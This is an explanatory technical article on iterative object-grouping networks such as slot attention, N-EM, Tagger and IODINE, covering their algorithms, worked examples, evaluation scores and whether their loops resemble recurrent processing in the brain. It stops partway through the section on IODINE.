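# Slot attention, capsule routing and iterative object grouping: how the loops work and whether they count as recurrence

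## What do object-grouping networks do, and why does their looping matter?

An object-grouping network is a neural network that turns an image into a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), each intended to describe one object. Engineers build such networks because it is easier to reason about a scene, or simulate how the things in it will collide, with a description of each thing than with a grid of pixels. Well-known designs include capsule networks and slot attention. Most such networks work in a loop. They assign parts of the image to candidate objects, revise the candidates' descriptions and assign the parts again, usually a handful of times, while the image stays the same. Experiments can show whether the repetition helps, but it is harder to determine whether it resembles the feedback in the brain that some neuroscientists tie to conscious vision.

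### The binding problem

A picture shows a red cube in front of a blue ball. The cube hides the middle of the ball, so blue appears on both sides of the cube. The first stage of a vision network, the encoder, turns this picture into a feature map, a grid of vectors that each encode the colours, edges and textures in one region of the image, and usually the region's position. One vector encodes red and a straight edge, while two others, from opposite sides of the cube, encode blue and a curve. The grid has no labels that mark the two blue regions as parts of one ball or separate the ball from the cube. The binding problem is how to group the features that belong to one object and keep them apart from the features of other objects.

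*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives a starker version. Suppose a network represents a whole image with one set of features, including units for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four units, but so does a green apple beside a red pear, so the features don't distinguish the two scenes. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out a simple form of this problem in 1961. A feature map reduces the problem because the colour and shape at each location share a vector, but most objects cover many locations.

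Greff and colleagues' claim that existing networks could not bind information flexibly now looks too strong. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, examined vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute a vector for each. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from two patch vectors whether the patches lie on the same object. The probe was most accurate on DINOv2-Large, a network trained on images without labels, where it was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The probe was least accurate, at 76.3%, on a network trained to fill in hidden patches, so how well the vectors capture object membership seems to depend on what the network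 was trained to do.

The signal also weakens with distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) used the same kind of probe but tested only pairs of patches from the same object. Accuracy fell from 97.5% on objects of two to four patches to 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more, mostly because the probe links two patches less often the further apart they are. It still links some distant patches, but those links depend more on the kind of object than on the individual object. With two balls in the picture, the probe would be more likely to confuse them with each other than to confuse a ball with a cube. Li and colleagues did find some information about individual objects beyond their class, so the two results differ in emphasis more than they conflict. Because the probe only classifies pairs, dividing the image into objects takes a further step that combines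 many pairwise results into groups, such as the forty regions that make up a ball.

### From image to slots and back

Slot-based networks make that decision explicit. They place a fixed number of slots between the encoder and the output. Slots are interchangeable vectors, each meant to end up describing one object. The version in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) learns without being given the objects' locations. A decoder turns the slots back into pixels to reconstruct the original image, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the original.

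The decoder works on each slot separately. In the description that Akan (2025) gives in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, it copies the slot vector to every position of a grid, adds the coordinates of each position, and runs a small convolutional network (one that applies the same local filters everywhere) over the result. Out come a coloured picture $x_j$ and a mask $m_j$, which gives the slot's share of each pixel. At any pixel the shares add up to one, and the final image is the sum

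$$x = \sum_j m_j \, x_j .$$

If training has gone well, one slot produces the red cube and a mask of its shape, another produces the visible parts of the ball, and a third produces the wall behind them. Together, the masks segment the image, and researchers can compare them with the true outlines.

The slots act as a bottleneck that encourages the network to separate objects. Each slot holds limited information and has to produce its part of the picture without help from the others, so the network benefits from putting things that vary together, such as the colour and outline of one ball, into the same slot. This doesn't guarantee one object per slot, because a slot can also lower the reconstruction error by representing half a ball, or the cube together with its shadow. Akan adds that this simple decoder tends to give blurry pictures of real, textured scenes, which is one reason later work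 replaced it.

### Attention and softmax

To fill a slot, the network has to gather information from some regions and leave out others. It usually does this with attention, which is a weighted average. The slot supplies one vector, the query, and each region supplies two, a key and a value. The network scores how well a region matches the slot by multiplying the query and the region's key entry by entry and adding up the products. In practice, it also divides the score by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector, to keep the numbers moderate. It then turns the scores into weights, and the slot receives the weighted average of the values.

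Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Given scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it returns

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} ,$$

so every weight is positive and together they add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one score lowers all the other weights.

In ordinary attention, each query's weights are normalised over the regions of the image, so two slots could both put most of their weight on the red cube. Locatello and colleagues instead apply softmax over the slots. The weights at each region then sum to one across the slots, so any weight the cube's slot gains there is lost by the other slots. Competition between slots refers to this normalisation.

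### Grouping by repetition

Grouping is circular, because a description of the ball helps determine which regions belong to it, and knowing those regions helps describe the ball. Statisticians have long dealt with this by starting from a guess and improving it. The standard method, k-means clustering, chooses $k$ points as centres, assigns every data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps.

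Suppose we want to group the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 around two centres, which start in poor positions at 1 and 2. In the first round, the centre at 1 gets only the number 1, while the other gets 2, 9 and 10 and moves to their average, 7. The number 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the second round corrects the grouping by moving 2 to that centre's group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, which is a fixed point, meaning that further rounds change nothing.

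Soft k-means assigns each data point partly to every centre instead of wholly to one. Locatello and colleagues liken slot attention to this method, with slots as the centres and image regions as the data points, though slot attention learns how to measure similarity and how to update a slot. Another reason to loop is that slots are interchangeable, so nothing reserves one in advance for cubes and another for balls. Greff and colleagues point out that the network therefore has to break the tie between identical slots and take the other slots into account when it fills any one of them.

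None of this proves that a network needs a loop. K-means is a fixed procedure that involves no training, whereas a deep network trained on a hundred thousand scenes might learn to group objects well in one pass, or to make a first guess good enough that later rounds add little.

### One pass, a loop, and a video

In a feedforward pass, information goes through each layer once, from input to output, so the number of layers fixes the amount of computation. A recurrent network has connections that lead back. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, distinguish lateral connections, through which a stage of processing influences its own next step, from feedback connections, through which it influences an earlier stage. A loop that only revises the slots therefore differs from one that changes an earlier stage, the feature map, even if both count as recurrent.

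Slot attention runs a loop over one still image. The encoder computes the feature map, and the network then applies the same update, with the same learned parameters, to the slots several times. Engineers call this reuse weight sharing, and each round is a refinement step. Because the steps are identical, an experimenter can change their number without retraining the network. Locatello and colleagues trained with three steps and then ran the network for more. A layered feedforward network has no equivalent setting. However, anyone can write out a loop of fixed length as a longer chain of layers that computes the same result, so the contrast is less clear than it seems.

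In video, a network can also repeat its update across frames. As the ball rolls out from behind the cube, the network can carry its slots from one frame to the next, so that the same slot keeps following the ball. Each round then brings new input, and the purpose is to track objects through time. Researchers call both kinds of repetition "recurrent". Locatello and colleagues state that they do not use temporal data and that their recurrent update refines the slots for a single static input. Video models don't have to loop across frames, either. Akan's own video model extracts slots from every frame and passes the whole sequence to a transformer.

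### Two scores for a grouping

Researchers need a score for grouping quality to tell whether a refinement step helps. Slots come in no particular order, so checking whether a specific slot, such as slot 3, represents the ball would not measure that quality.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) gets round this by looking at pairs of pixels. For each pair, the true segmentation puts the two pixels in the same object or in different ones, and so does the predicted segmentation. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two agree. Even a random grouping agrees on many pairs, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $E$, and rescales:

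$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E}{1 - E} .$$

Suppose a picture has three cube pixels and three ball pixels, and a network assigns one ball pixel to the cube. Its segmentation agrees with the correct one on 10 of the 15 pixel pairs, a Rand index of 0.67. Random grouping into segments of the same sizes would average 0.51. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which corrects for chance, is only 0.32. A perfect match has an ARI of 1, and random groupings average 0. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) notes that the ARI can also be negative. Many papers multiply it by 100.

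Many researchers, including Locatello and colleagues, also drop every pixel that truly belongs to the background before they compute the score. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) points out that errors confined to the background therefore do not lower the score. A slot that covers the ball and half the wall can score as well as one that traces the ball exactly. A high foreground ARI thus shows that a network told the objects apart, but is little evidence that it found their outlines. *xMOD* (2025) uses a variant that includes the background, but warns that both versions count pixels and so favour methods that get the large objects right.

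Mean best overlap (mBO) is stricter about outlines than foreground ARI. The overlap between a predicted mask $P$ and a true mask $G$ is the number of pixels they share divided by the number that either covers, $|P \cap G| / |P \cup G|$. If the ball has 100 visible pixels and a mask covers 80 of them plus 20 pixels of wall, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. For each true object, mBO takes the highest overlap with any predicted mask, then averages these values over the objects. The 20 wall pixels lower mBO but don't affect foreground ARI. However, mBO can use the same predicted mask for several objects, so a mask that covers both the cube and the ball may count for each of them, with a poor overlap.

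For video, *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) computes each score both frame by frame and over the whole clip. If a network's slots swap the cube and the ball halfway through, only the whole-clip scores drop.

### The link to consciousness

The loops interest people who study consciousness because of recurrent processing theory, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's proposal that conscious seeing arises when signals in the visual cortex travel back from later areas to earlier ones. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, argues that the brain extracts features such as colour and orientation whether or not a person consciously sees the stimulus, while grouping those features into objects and separating figure from ground go together with conscious seeing. Slot attention and its relatives repeatedly process a map of features to group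 it into objects, which resembles the process the theory describes. The resemblance might be superficial, since a loop that revises a handful of slots could be very different from signals returning to early visual cortex, and the repetition may turn out to contribute little to the grouping.

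## How does slot attention divide an image into objects?

Slot attention turns the encoder's feature map into slots, using a procedure that Locatello and colleagues give in full in eleven lines of pseudocode. Researchers have since replaced the encoders and decoders around it many times, but the procedure itself is still in use. *Slot-RAE* (2026), for example, applies the standard version to a feature map from the large pretrained encoder DINOv3.

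### The algorithm

The input is a feature map of $N$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each region of the image. For images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, the original network used 128 × 128 = 16,384 regions, with 64 numbers in each vector. The encoder adds each region's position to its vector because slot attention treats the regions as an unordered set and would otherwise have no information about where they are. When Locatello and colleagues left the positions out, the network grouped pixels into objects much less accurately.

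Before the loop begins, the network draws $K$ starting slots at random from a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). All slots share the same mean and spread, which the network learns during training. The original network had seven slots for scenes with up to six objects.

A refinement step starts with scores. Learned linear maps turn each region into a key $k(x_i)$ and a value $v(x_i)$, and each slot into a query $q(s_j)$. Since the feature map stays fixed during the loop, so do the keys and values, and only the queries change from step to step. A softmax over the slots turns the score $M_{ij}$ of each region $i$ for each slot $j$ into an attention weight:

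$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}} .$$

Each slot then collects a weighted mean of the values:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{lj}} \, v(x_i) .$$

The denominator is the total weight that slot $j$ has across the image. Dividing by it gives an average instead of a sum, so a slot attending to a small ball receives a vector of roughly the same magnitude as a slot attending to a large wall.

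The vector $u_j$ goes into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network originally designed for sequences such as sentences. The GRU computes a candidate for the new slot from the old slot and $u_j$. For each of the slot's 64 entries, it also computes a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to keep. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network with a few layers, then computes a correction from the new slot and adds it to that slot. Locatello and colleagues treat this residual MLP as optional. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread, comes before the attention and again before the MLP, mainly to speed up training.

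The GRU and the MLP process each slot separately, with the same parameters for all slots, so slots affect one another only through the softmax.

The original network runs three of these steps and passes the slots to the decoder. No line of the algorithm refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues say that the procedure doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by area of the image, and that the training task has to push it towards grouping by object.

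### A worked example

This example uses an image with four regions, two red and two blue. Each red region has the feature vector (1, 0) and each blue one has (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the keys, queries and values are the vectors themselves, and the GRU and the MLP are left out, so each slot becomes a weighted mean of the region vectors. The dot products are multiplied by a sharpness of 4 instead of $1/\sqrt{D}$. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4), slightly closer to red, and slot B starts at (0.4, 0.6), slightly closer to blue.

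At a red region, the dot products are 0.6 for slot A and 0.4 for slot B, which the sharpness turns into scores of 2.4 and 1.6. Softmax gives slot A a share of

$$\frac{e^{2.4}}{e^{2.4} + e^{1.6}} = 0.690$$

and slot B the remaining 0.310. At a blue region the shares are the other way round. Slot A's weights over the four regions are 0.690, 0.690, 0.310 and 0.310, which add up to 2, so its weighted mean is (0.690, 0.310). Slot B becomes (0.310, 0.690).

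Both slots are now purer, so their scores differ more in the next step. Slot A's share of each red region rises to 0.821, then 0.929, then 0.969, and slot B's share of each blue region rises in the same way. Each step only compares and averages, but after four steps a small initial difference between the slots has become a nearly complete division of the regions. The share levels off at about 0.979 because softmax weights are always less than one.

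This depends on the sharpness. With a sharpness of 1, slot A's share falls from 0.550 to 0.525 to 0.512, and both slots drift towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the whole image. The threshold for these four regions is a sharpness of 2. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) gives the general rule for soft k-means. If the assignment is too soft for the spread of the data, centres that all sit at the data's mean will stay there, even after a small push. A trained slot attention network can avoid this because its learned key and query maps can make the scores large enough.

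### What the softmax axis changes

The cross-attention in most transformers applies softmax over the regions instead of the slots. In the example above it would produce the same numbers, because the two slots start as mirror images. The results differ when both slots match the same regions more strongly.

Suppose slot A starts at (0.9, 0.1) and slot B at (0.6, 0.4), so both start closer to red than to blue. Under ordinary cross-attention, slot B's weights don't depend on slot A. Slot B puts 0.690 of its weight on the red regions in the first step, then 0.821, 0.929 and 0.969 in the next three. Slot A concentrates on the red regions faster. After four steps, both slots describe the red regions and neither describes the blue ones.

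With softmax over the slots, the scores at a red region are 3.6 for slot A and 2.4 for slot B, so slot A gets a share of 0.769 and slot B gets 0.231. At a blue region the scores are 0.4 and 1.6, and the shares are reversed. After one step slot B is at (0.231, 0.769). It started closer to red than to blue, but slot A matched red better, so most of slot B's weight went to blue. By the fourth step slot A's share of the red regions is 0.975. The slots compete only in the sense that the shares at each region depend on the differences between their scores, so a slot can end up with an object because the other slots match it even less well. The normalisation also makes the shares at each region add up to one, so no region is left out.

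Experiments suggest that the choice of softmax axis matters a great deal. When Locatello and colleagues applied the softmax over the regions instead of the slots, performance dropped sharply, both in finding objects without labels and in a supervised task where the network lists each object's shape, colour, material, size and position. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2022), in *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations*, also found competition important in experiments on CLEVR. *Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations* looks for the smallest change that lets a standard transformer match slot attention, and reports that inverting the attention is enough for competitive results in several domains. This suggests that the softmax axis matters more than the particular update rule.

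Competition does not guarantee one slot per object, however. Two slots can each take half the weight at every region of a ball, and the shares still add up to one. Taking the weighted mean divides by each slot's total weight, which cancels the halving, so both slots receive the same average that a single slot would if it took all the weight. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of duplication in recent models, where several slots attend to overlapping parts of one object. The paper's method merges slots whose attention maps overlap strongly. On MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes with scanned objects, merging during training raised mBO from 42.4 to 48.4.

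The weighted mean also loses information about what fraction of the image a slot holds. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, prove that no fixed formula can recover this fraction from $u_j$. They replaced the mean with a sum divided by the number of regions, which keeps the information, and the network performed better with more objects and slots than in training. Locatello and colleagues had found a weighted sum worse than the mean, but they didn't say how they scaled it. Krimmel and colleagues infer that they didn't scale it at all, which can produce very large vectors with 16,384 regions. The original result is therefore probably evidence against unscaled sums more than against sums in general.

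Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module*, point out that two different groups of regions can have the same mean. Their slots store both the mean of the assigned vectors and how widely the vectors spread around it, which improved results on several tasks.

### Why the slots start at random

Suppose slots A and B both start at (0.6, 0.4). The two slots have equal scores at every region, so each gets a share of 0.5 everywhere and becomes the average of the whole image, (0.5, 0.5). The next step changes nothing. Adding the GRU and the MLP back in wouldn't separate them, because both functions would receive the same inputs for each slot. Slots that start equal therefore stay equal for as long as the loop runs.

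Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs*, make the same point with a picture of two cats and a dog. A network that uses two identical "cat" queries to locate the cats returns the same answer twice, the midpoint between them. Random starting vectors avoid this because two independent draws from a Gaussian are practically never equal.

Slots that are merely similar are also hard to separate, as *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) notes, because a continuous function maps similar inputs to similar outputs. In the toy example, each step close to a tie multiplies the gap between the slots by half the sharpness, which here doubles it. If slot A starts at (0.501, 0.499) and slot B at (0.499, 0.501), slot A's share of the red regions goes 0.502, 0.504, 0.508. The slots are still almost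 the same after three steps, when the network would have to stop.

The starting noise therefore has to be large enough for the loop to separate the slots. Zhang and colleagues add that too much noise makes the model unreliable, and that slots can still become nearly identical after a good random start. This can happen during the loop to the leftover slots when a scene has fewer objects than slots. If two new objects then enter a video, those slots tend to receive the same mixture of both. The researchers' version of slot attention runs a small optimisation inside each step to amplify tiny differences between similar slots, and it works even when all slots start from the same vector.

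Other researchers have tried to replace the random draw with something more informative. In *MetaSlot*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name random initialisation and the fixed number of slots as the two main limits of slot attention. They run the procedure once, match the resulting slots to a stored list of learned prototypes, drop duplicates and run it again from the prototypes. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) starts the slots from features of the image itself, which reduces the number of steps needed from three to one.

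### Why any slot can hold any object

All the learned parameters in slot attention belong to the procedure, and none belong to a particular slot. Slot 3 has the same query map, the same GRU and the same starting distribution as slot 5. The order of the slots therefore carries no information, a property that mathematicians call permutation equivariance. Locatello and colleagues state it together with a matching property of the regions. If $\pi_i$ reorders the regions and $\pi_s$ reorders the starting slots, then

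$$\mathrm{SlotAttention}(\pi_i x, \, \pi_s s) = \pi_s \, \mathrm{SlotAttention}(x, s) .$$

The proof follows the algorithm's steps. Each score depends on one region and one slot, so reordering either just reorders the table of scores. The softmax divides by a sum over all slots, which is the same in any order. The weighted mean is a sum over regions, so their order doesn't affect it. The GRU and the MLP apply the same function to every slot. For example, if the starting vector that led to the red cube moves from position 1 to position 3, the cube ends up in slot 3 and nothing else changes.

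Training can't turn slot 3 into the slot for cubes, because any initial bias in a slot comes from its random vector, and the network draws a new one for every image. A capsule is a group of units whose joint activity describes one part or object and its pose. Capsule networks usually learn a separate transformation for each pair of lower and higher capsules, so a given capsule, unlike a slot, can come to stand for one kind of thing. Greff and colleagues therefore call capsules "category slots". They point out that a network with one capsule per category can't represent two objects of the same category, but that the categories make the capsules differ from one another, whereas slot attention needs noise to do this for its slots.

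Locatello and colleagues compare their slots to object files, a psychology term for temporary records that can hold the properties of any object in view. Their network appears to handle several copies of the same object well, including in a scene where two identical objects partly overlap.

Because the slots are interchangeable and all start from the same distribution, an engineer can also add more after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then gave it eleven slots and scenes of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well. They lost this option when they gave each slot its own learned mean and spread, because an extra slot would have had no learned mean or spread. This change helped slightly on the supervised task but lowered scores on finding objects without labels.

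### How close it is to soft k-means

In the version of soft k-means that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives, the weight of centre $c_j$ at a point $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{-|x - c_j|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_l e^{-|x - c_l|^2 / 2\sigma^2}} .$$

Soft k-means also has competition between the centres, because the sum in the denominator runs over them. This competition distinguishes both methods from ordinary cross-attention.

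Slot attention and soft k-means differ less than it seems in how they measure similarity. Soft k-means uses the squared distance, which expands to $|x|^2 - 2\,x \cdot c_j + |c_j|^2$. The term $|x|^2$ is the same for all centres and cancels, which leaves the dot product and a penalty for long centre vectors. Slot attention has no such penalty, but layer normalisation gives the slots similar lengths before the comparison, so the penalty would make little difference. In the worked example that began with mirror-image slots, the lengths are always equal, and soft k-means with $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ gives identical numbers. Krimmel and colleagues argue that the statistical method closest to slot attention is one that clusters vectors by direction, using von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are roughly bell curves on the surface of a sphere.

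The larger difference is that slot attention has learned parts. Locatello and colleagues measured what these parts add by removing the projections, the layer normalisation inside slot attention and the GRU together, which leaves soft k-means with dot products. On CLEVR6, the CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, the ARI fell from 98.8 to 75.5. That is still a respectable score for plain clustering, probably because the encoder was still being trained. Gradient descent could move the feature vectors of one object closer together until even a simple method grouped most of them correctly.

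### The original results

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues tested slot attention on three synthetic datasets. CLEVR6 contains rendered solids on a grey floor, Multi-dSprites contains up to five flat coloured shapes that can overlap, and Tetrominoes contains three figures made of blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. The scores below are foreground ARI in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

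| | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| Single-pass MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The Tetrominoes average for slot attention leaves out one of the five runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues say that such a failure is easy to spot during training because the reconstruction error stays high. Still, it shows that the same algorithm can settle on a grouping unrelated to objects.

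Slot attention scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, so colour was not essential there. It scored only 69.4 on a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on black, perhaps because overlapping white shapes have no visible edge between them. All of these scenes are simple by current standards, and the original network struggles with textured and natural images.

The gap between the two rows of the table is large, but it is weak evidence about the loop's effect. The MLP baseline shrinks the feature map to 16 × 16, flattens it into one long vector, and computes all the slots from that vector in a single pass. It lacks attention and competition as well as a loop, and its slots come in a fixed order. The network must therefore learn which output position should hold which object, although the scenes provide no natural order. Locatello and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor scores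 to the ordered slots. On Tetrominoes its standard deviation across runs was 34.3, larger than its average, so some runs must have done far better than others. A cleaner test of looping would change only the number of steps in slot attention.

The attention maps, which Locatello and colleagues show for a few CLEVR6 images, give a more direct view of what the steps do. After the first step, a single slot still covers parts of several objects. From the second step on, the slots settle on individual objects. The plain background usually stays spread across all the slots, which does not lower the foreground ARI.

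The network that produced these maps was always trained with three steps, and its error was computed only after the last one. Training never penalised a poor grouping after step one, so the mixed objects at that step don't prove that a network trained to use only one step would fail to separate them.

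## How do neural expectation maximization and IODINE infer objects step by step?

Slot attention runs its decoder only once, after the last refinement step, so its loop never compares the slots with the original image. Two older networks, neural expectation maximization (N-EM) and IODINE, make this comparison at every step. They turn their current descriptions of the objects into pictures, compute where the pictures differ from the input, and use the differences to revise the descriptions. Both treat grouping as the statistical problem of finding the objects that most probably produced the image.

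### An image as a mixture

A mixture model assumes that data come from several hidden sources. For an image with $D$ pixels, the sources are $K$ components, ideally one for each object. Every component predicts a value for every pixel, but only one component produces each pixel. If component $k$ predicts $\psi_{ik}$ at pixel $i$ and produces a share $\pi_k$ of all pixels, the probability of the image is

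$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, p(x_i \mid \psi_{ik}) .$$

The sum is there because the image doesn't reveal which component produced a pixel. Expectation maximization (EM), a standard method since the 1970s, deals with this by alternating between two steps. The E-step keeps the components fixed and computes their responsibilities, meaning the probability that component $k$ produced pixel $i$:

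$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \, p(x_i \mid \psi_{ik})}{\sum_{j} \pi_j \, p(x_i \mid \psi_{ij})} .$$

The responsibilities at each pixel add up to one, so this is again competition. The M-step keeps the responsibilities fixed and changes the components to maximise

$$Q = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \gamma_{ik} \left[ \log \pi_k + \log p(x_i \mid \psi_{ik}) \right] .$$

If each component is a single colour $\mu_k$ plus Gaussian noise, the best new colour is a weighted mean, $\mu_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik} x_i / \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. If the components also have equal shares and a fixed noise level, EM is the same as soft k-means. But a component with only one colour can't represent a striped ball or the ball's position in the picture.

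### N-EM puts a network inside the mixture

In *Neural Expectation Maximization*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2017) give each component a vector $\theta_k$ and train a network $f_\phi$ to decode it into a prediction for every pixel, $\psi_{ik} = f_\phi(\theta_k)_i$. One component can then predict a white triangle in the top left corner while another predicts a white square further down.

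The E-step stays the same. Suppose components A and B have equal shares, and at one pixel A gives white a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.2. If the pixel is white, A's responsibility is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If it is black, A's responsibility is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11. As *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping* (2019) points out, the shares $\pi_k$ in N-EM are the same at every pixel. The grouping therefore depends on which component predicts each pixel better, and the network never outputs a mask directly.

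The M-step has to change, because no formula gives the best $\theta_k$ once a nonlinear network lies between the vector and the pixels. N-EM takes a gradient step instead. For pixels with Gaussian noise it is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta \sum_{i} \gamma_{ik} \, (x_i - \psi_{ik}) \, \frac{\partial \psi_{ik}}{\partial \theta_k} ,$$

where the step size $\eta$ absorbs the constant noise term. The bracket is the error at each pixel. The responsibility scales it, so a component mostly corrects errors on its own pixels, and the derivative translates pixel errors into a change of the vector. With a small enough step size, repeating the two steps leads to a local optimum of the image's probability.

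All this assumes a decoder that already produces sensible objects. To train one, Greff and colleagues unroll the loop into a chain of steps and send the error back through all of them to the decoder's parameters. The loss has two parts. The first trains each component to predict the pixels it is responsible for. The second pushes its predictions for the remaining pixels towards a fixed default, because without this penalty the component could predict anything there, including other objects. The researchers also add noise to the input, since a network with enough capacity could otherwise copy the image without learning anything about objects.

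A variant called RNN-EM replaces the gradient step with a recurrent network that receives the weighted errors $\gamma_{ik}(\psi_{ik} - x_i)$ and learns how to update $\theta_k$. It gives up the mathematical guarantee but works much better. On small black-and-white images of three triangles and squares, RNN-EM scored 0.826 and plain N-EM 0.475 on adjusted mutual information (AMI), another measure of agreement between groupings that is about 0 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect match. N-EM did worse mainly when shapes overlapped. Both versions ran for 15 steps, so the comparison shows the benefit of a learned update more than the benefit of many steps.

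The researchers also ran RNN-EM on video, with one step per frame. A version trained on 20-frame videos of two drifting handwritten digits scored 0.819. The same network scored 0.619 when given a single still image and 50 steps, so the update it learned on moving digits could also group still ones, though less well. Its score on video improved further when clips were longer than those used in training, but each extra step also added a new frame, so this improvement doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

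### Tagger and relational N-EM

*Tagger* (Greff, Rasmus and colleagues, 2016), N-EM's immediate predecessor, also learned its update. It trained a network to remove noise from images by splitting them into groups. For each group at each step, the network receives the group's current picture and mask, the remaining error, and a measure of how well the group explains each pixel compared with the other groups. It then outputs a new picture and mask. Unlike N-EM, *Tagger* has no compact vector for each object.

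On images with two overlapping textured digits on a textured background, Tagger gets the background right in the first step, usually corrects the texture of the upper digit in the second, and works out the partly hidden digit after that. Greff and colleagues conclude that grouping needs iteration. In support of this, the training loss counts the output of every step, so it favors getting as much as possible right in the first. But the order in which a trained loop solves a problem doesn't show that a deeper network would need a loop to solve it. On simple shapes, Tagger's best version scored 0.95 after three steps and only 0.97 after five.

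N-EM also updates each object's vector independently of the others, which is a drawback when balls collide. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues, 2018) adds a network that computes how every other object affects a given object, then takes a weighted sum of these effects. On videos of bouncing balls, the learned weights rise when two balls collide. The model can also predict where a ball will reappear after passing behind an invisible curtain. But training became unstable with more than about ten components, and neither this model nor RNN-EM worked well on colour images when IODINE's developers tried them.

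### Learning how to infer

N-EM keeps one best guess for each object. IODINE keeps a probability distribution, the posterior, over possible descriptions of each object given the image. The exact posterior is too expensive to compute, so IODINE uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match within a simple family of distributions. Here the family consists of Gaussians. The parameters $\lambda$ hold a mean and a spread for every entry of the description $z$, and the search tries to minimise

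$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\lambda(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] .$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the Gaussian $q_\lambda$ lies from a standard starting distribution $p(z)$. It penalises descriptions that are more specific than necessary. The second term is large when descriptions drawn from $q_\lambda$ reconstruct the image badly.

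Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ separately for each image by gradient descent takes many steps. Amortised inference spreads the computation over many images by training an encoder to map any image to $\lambda$ in one pass. This is fast but usually less accurate than a separate search for each image, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, combine the two approaches. They train a network to carry out the search:

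$$\lambda_{t+1} = f_\phi(\lambda_t, \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}_t) .$$

At each step the network $f_\phi$ receives the current estimate and the gradient, which measures how small changes to the estimate would change the loss, and it outputs a better estimate. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case in which $f_\phi$ subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient. Another version uses the errors between the image and its reconstruction instead of the gradient. Marino and colleagues show that a standard encoder is roughly the one-step case of this version, because every image starts from the same estimate and so the first error is a shifted and rescaled copy of the image.

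Iterating helped in all their comparisons between architectures that differed only in their inputs. The gains on images were small. On handwritten digits, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 84.14 to 83.84. On a collection of texts, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts words, fell more clearly, from 323 to 285. The iterative models also used more computation per example. In one test on digits, a model trained with 16 steps remained stable over hundreds of steps.

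### One step of IODINE

In *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) apply this method to a mixture model of objects. They argue that a one-pass encoder suits this model poorly. Any slot can explain any pixel, but only one needs to, so the slots can't be filled independently. Slots are also interchangeable, so seven slots can hold the same descriptions in 5,040 equally good orders, and a single Gaussian can't represent them all.

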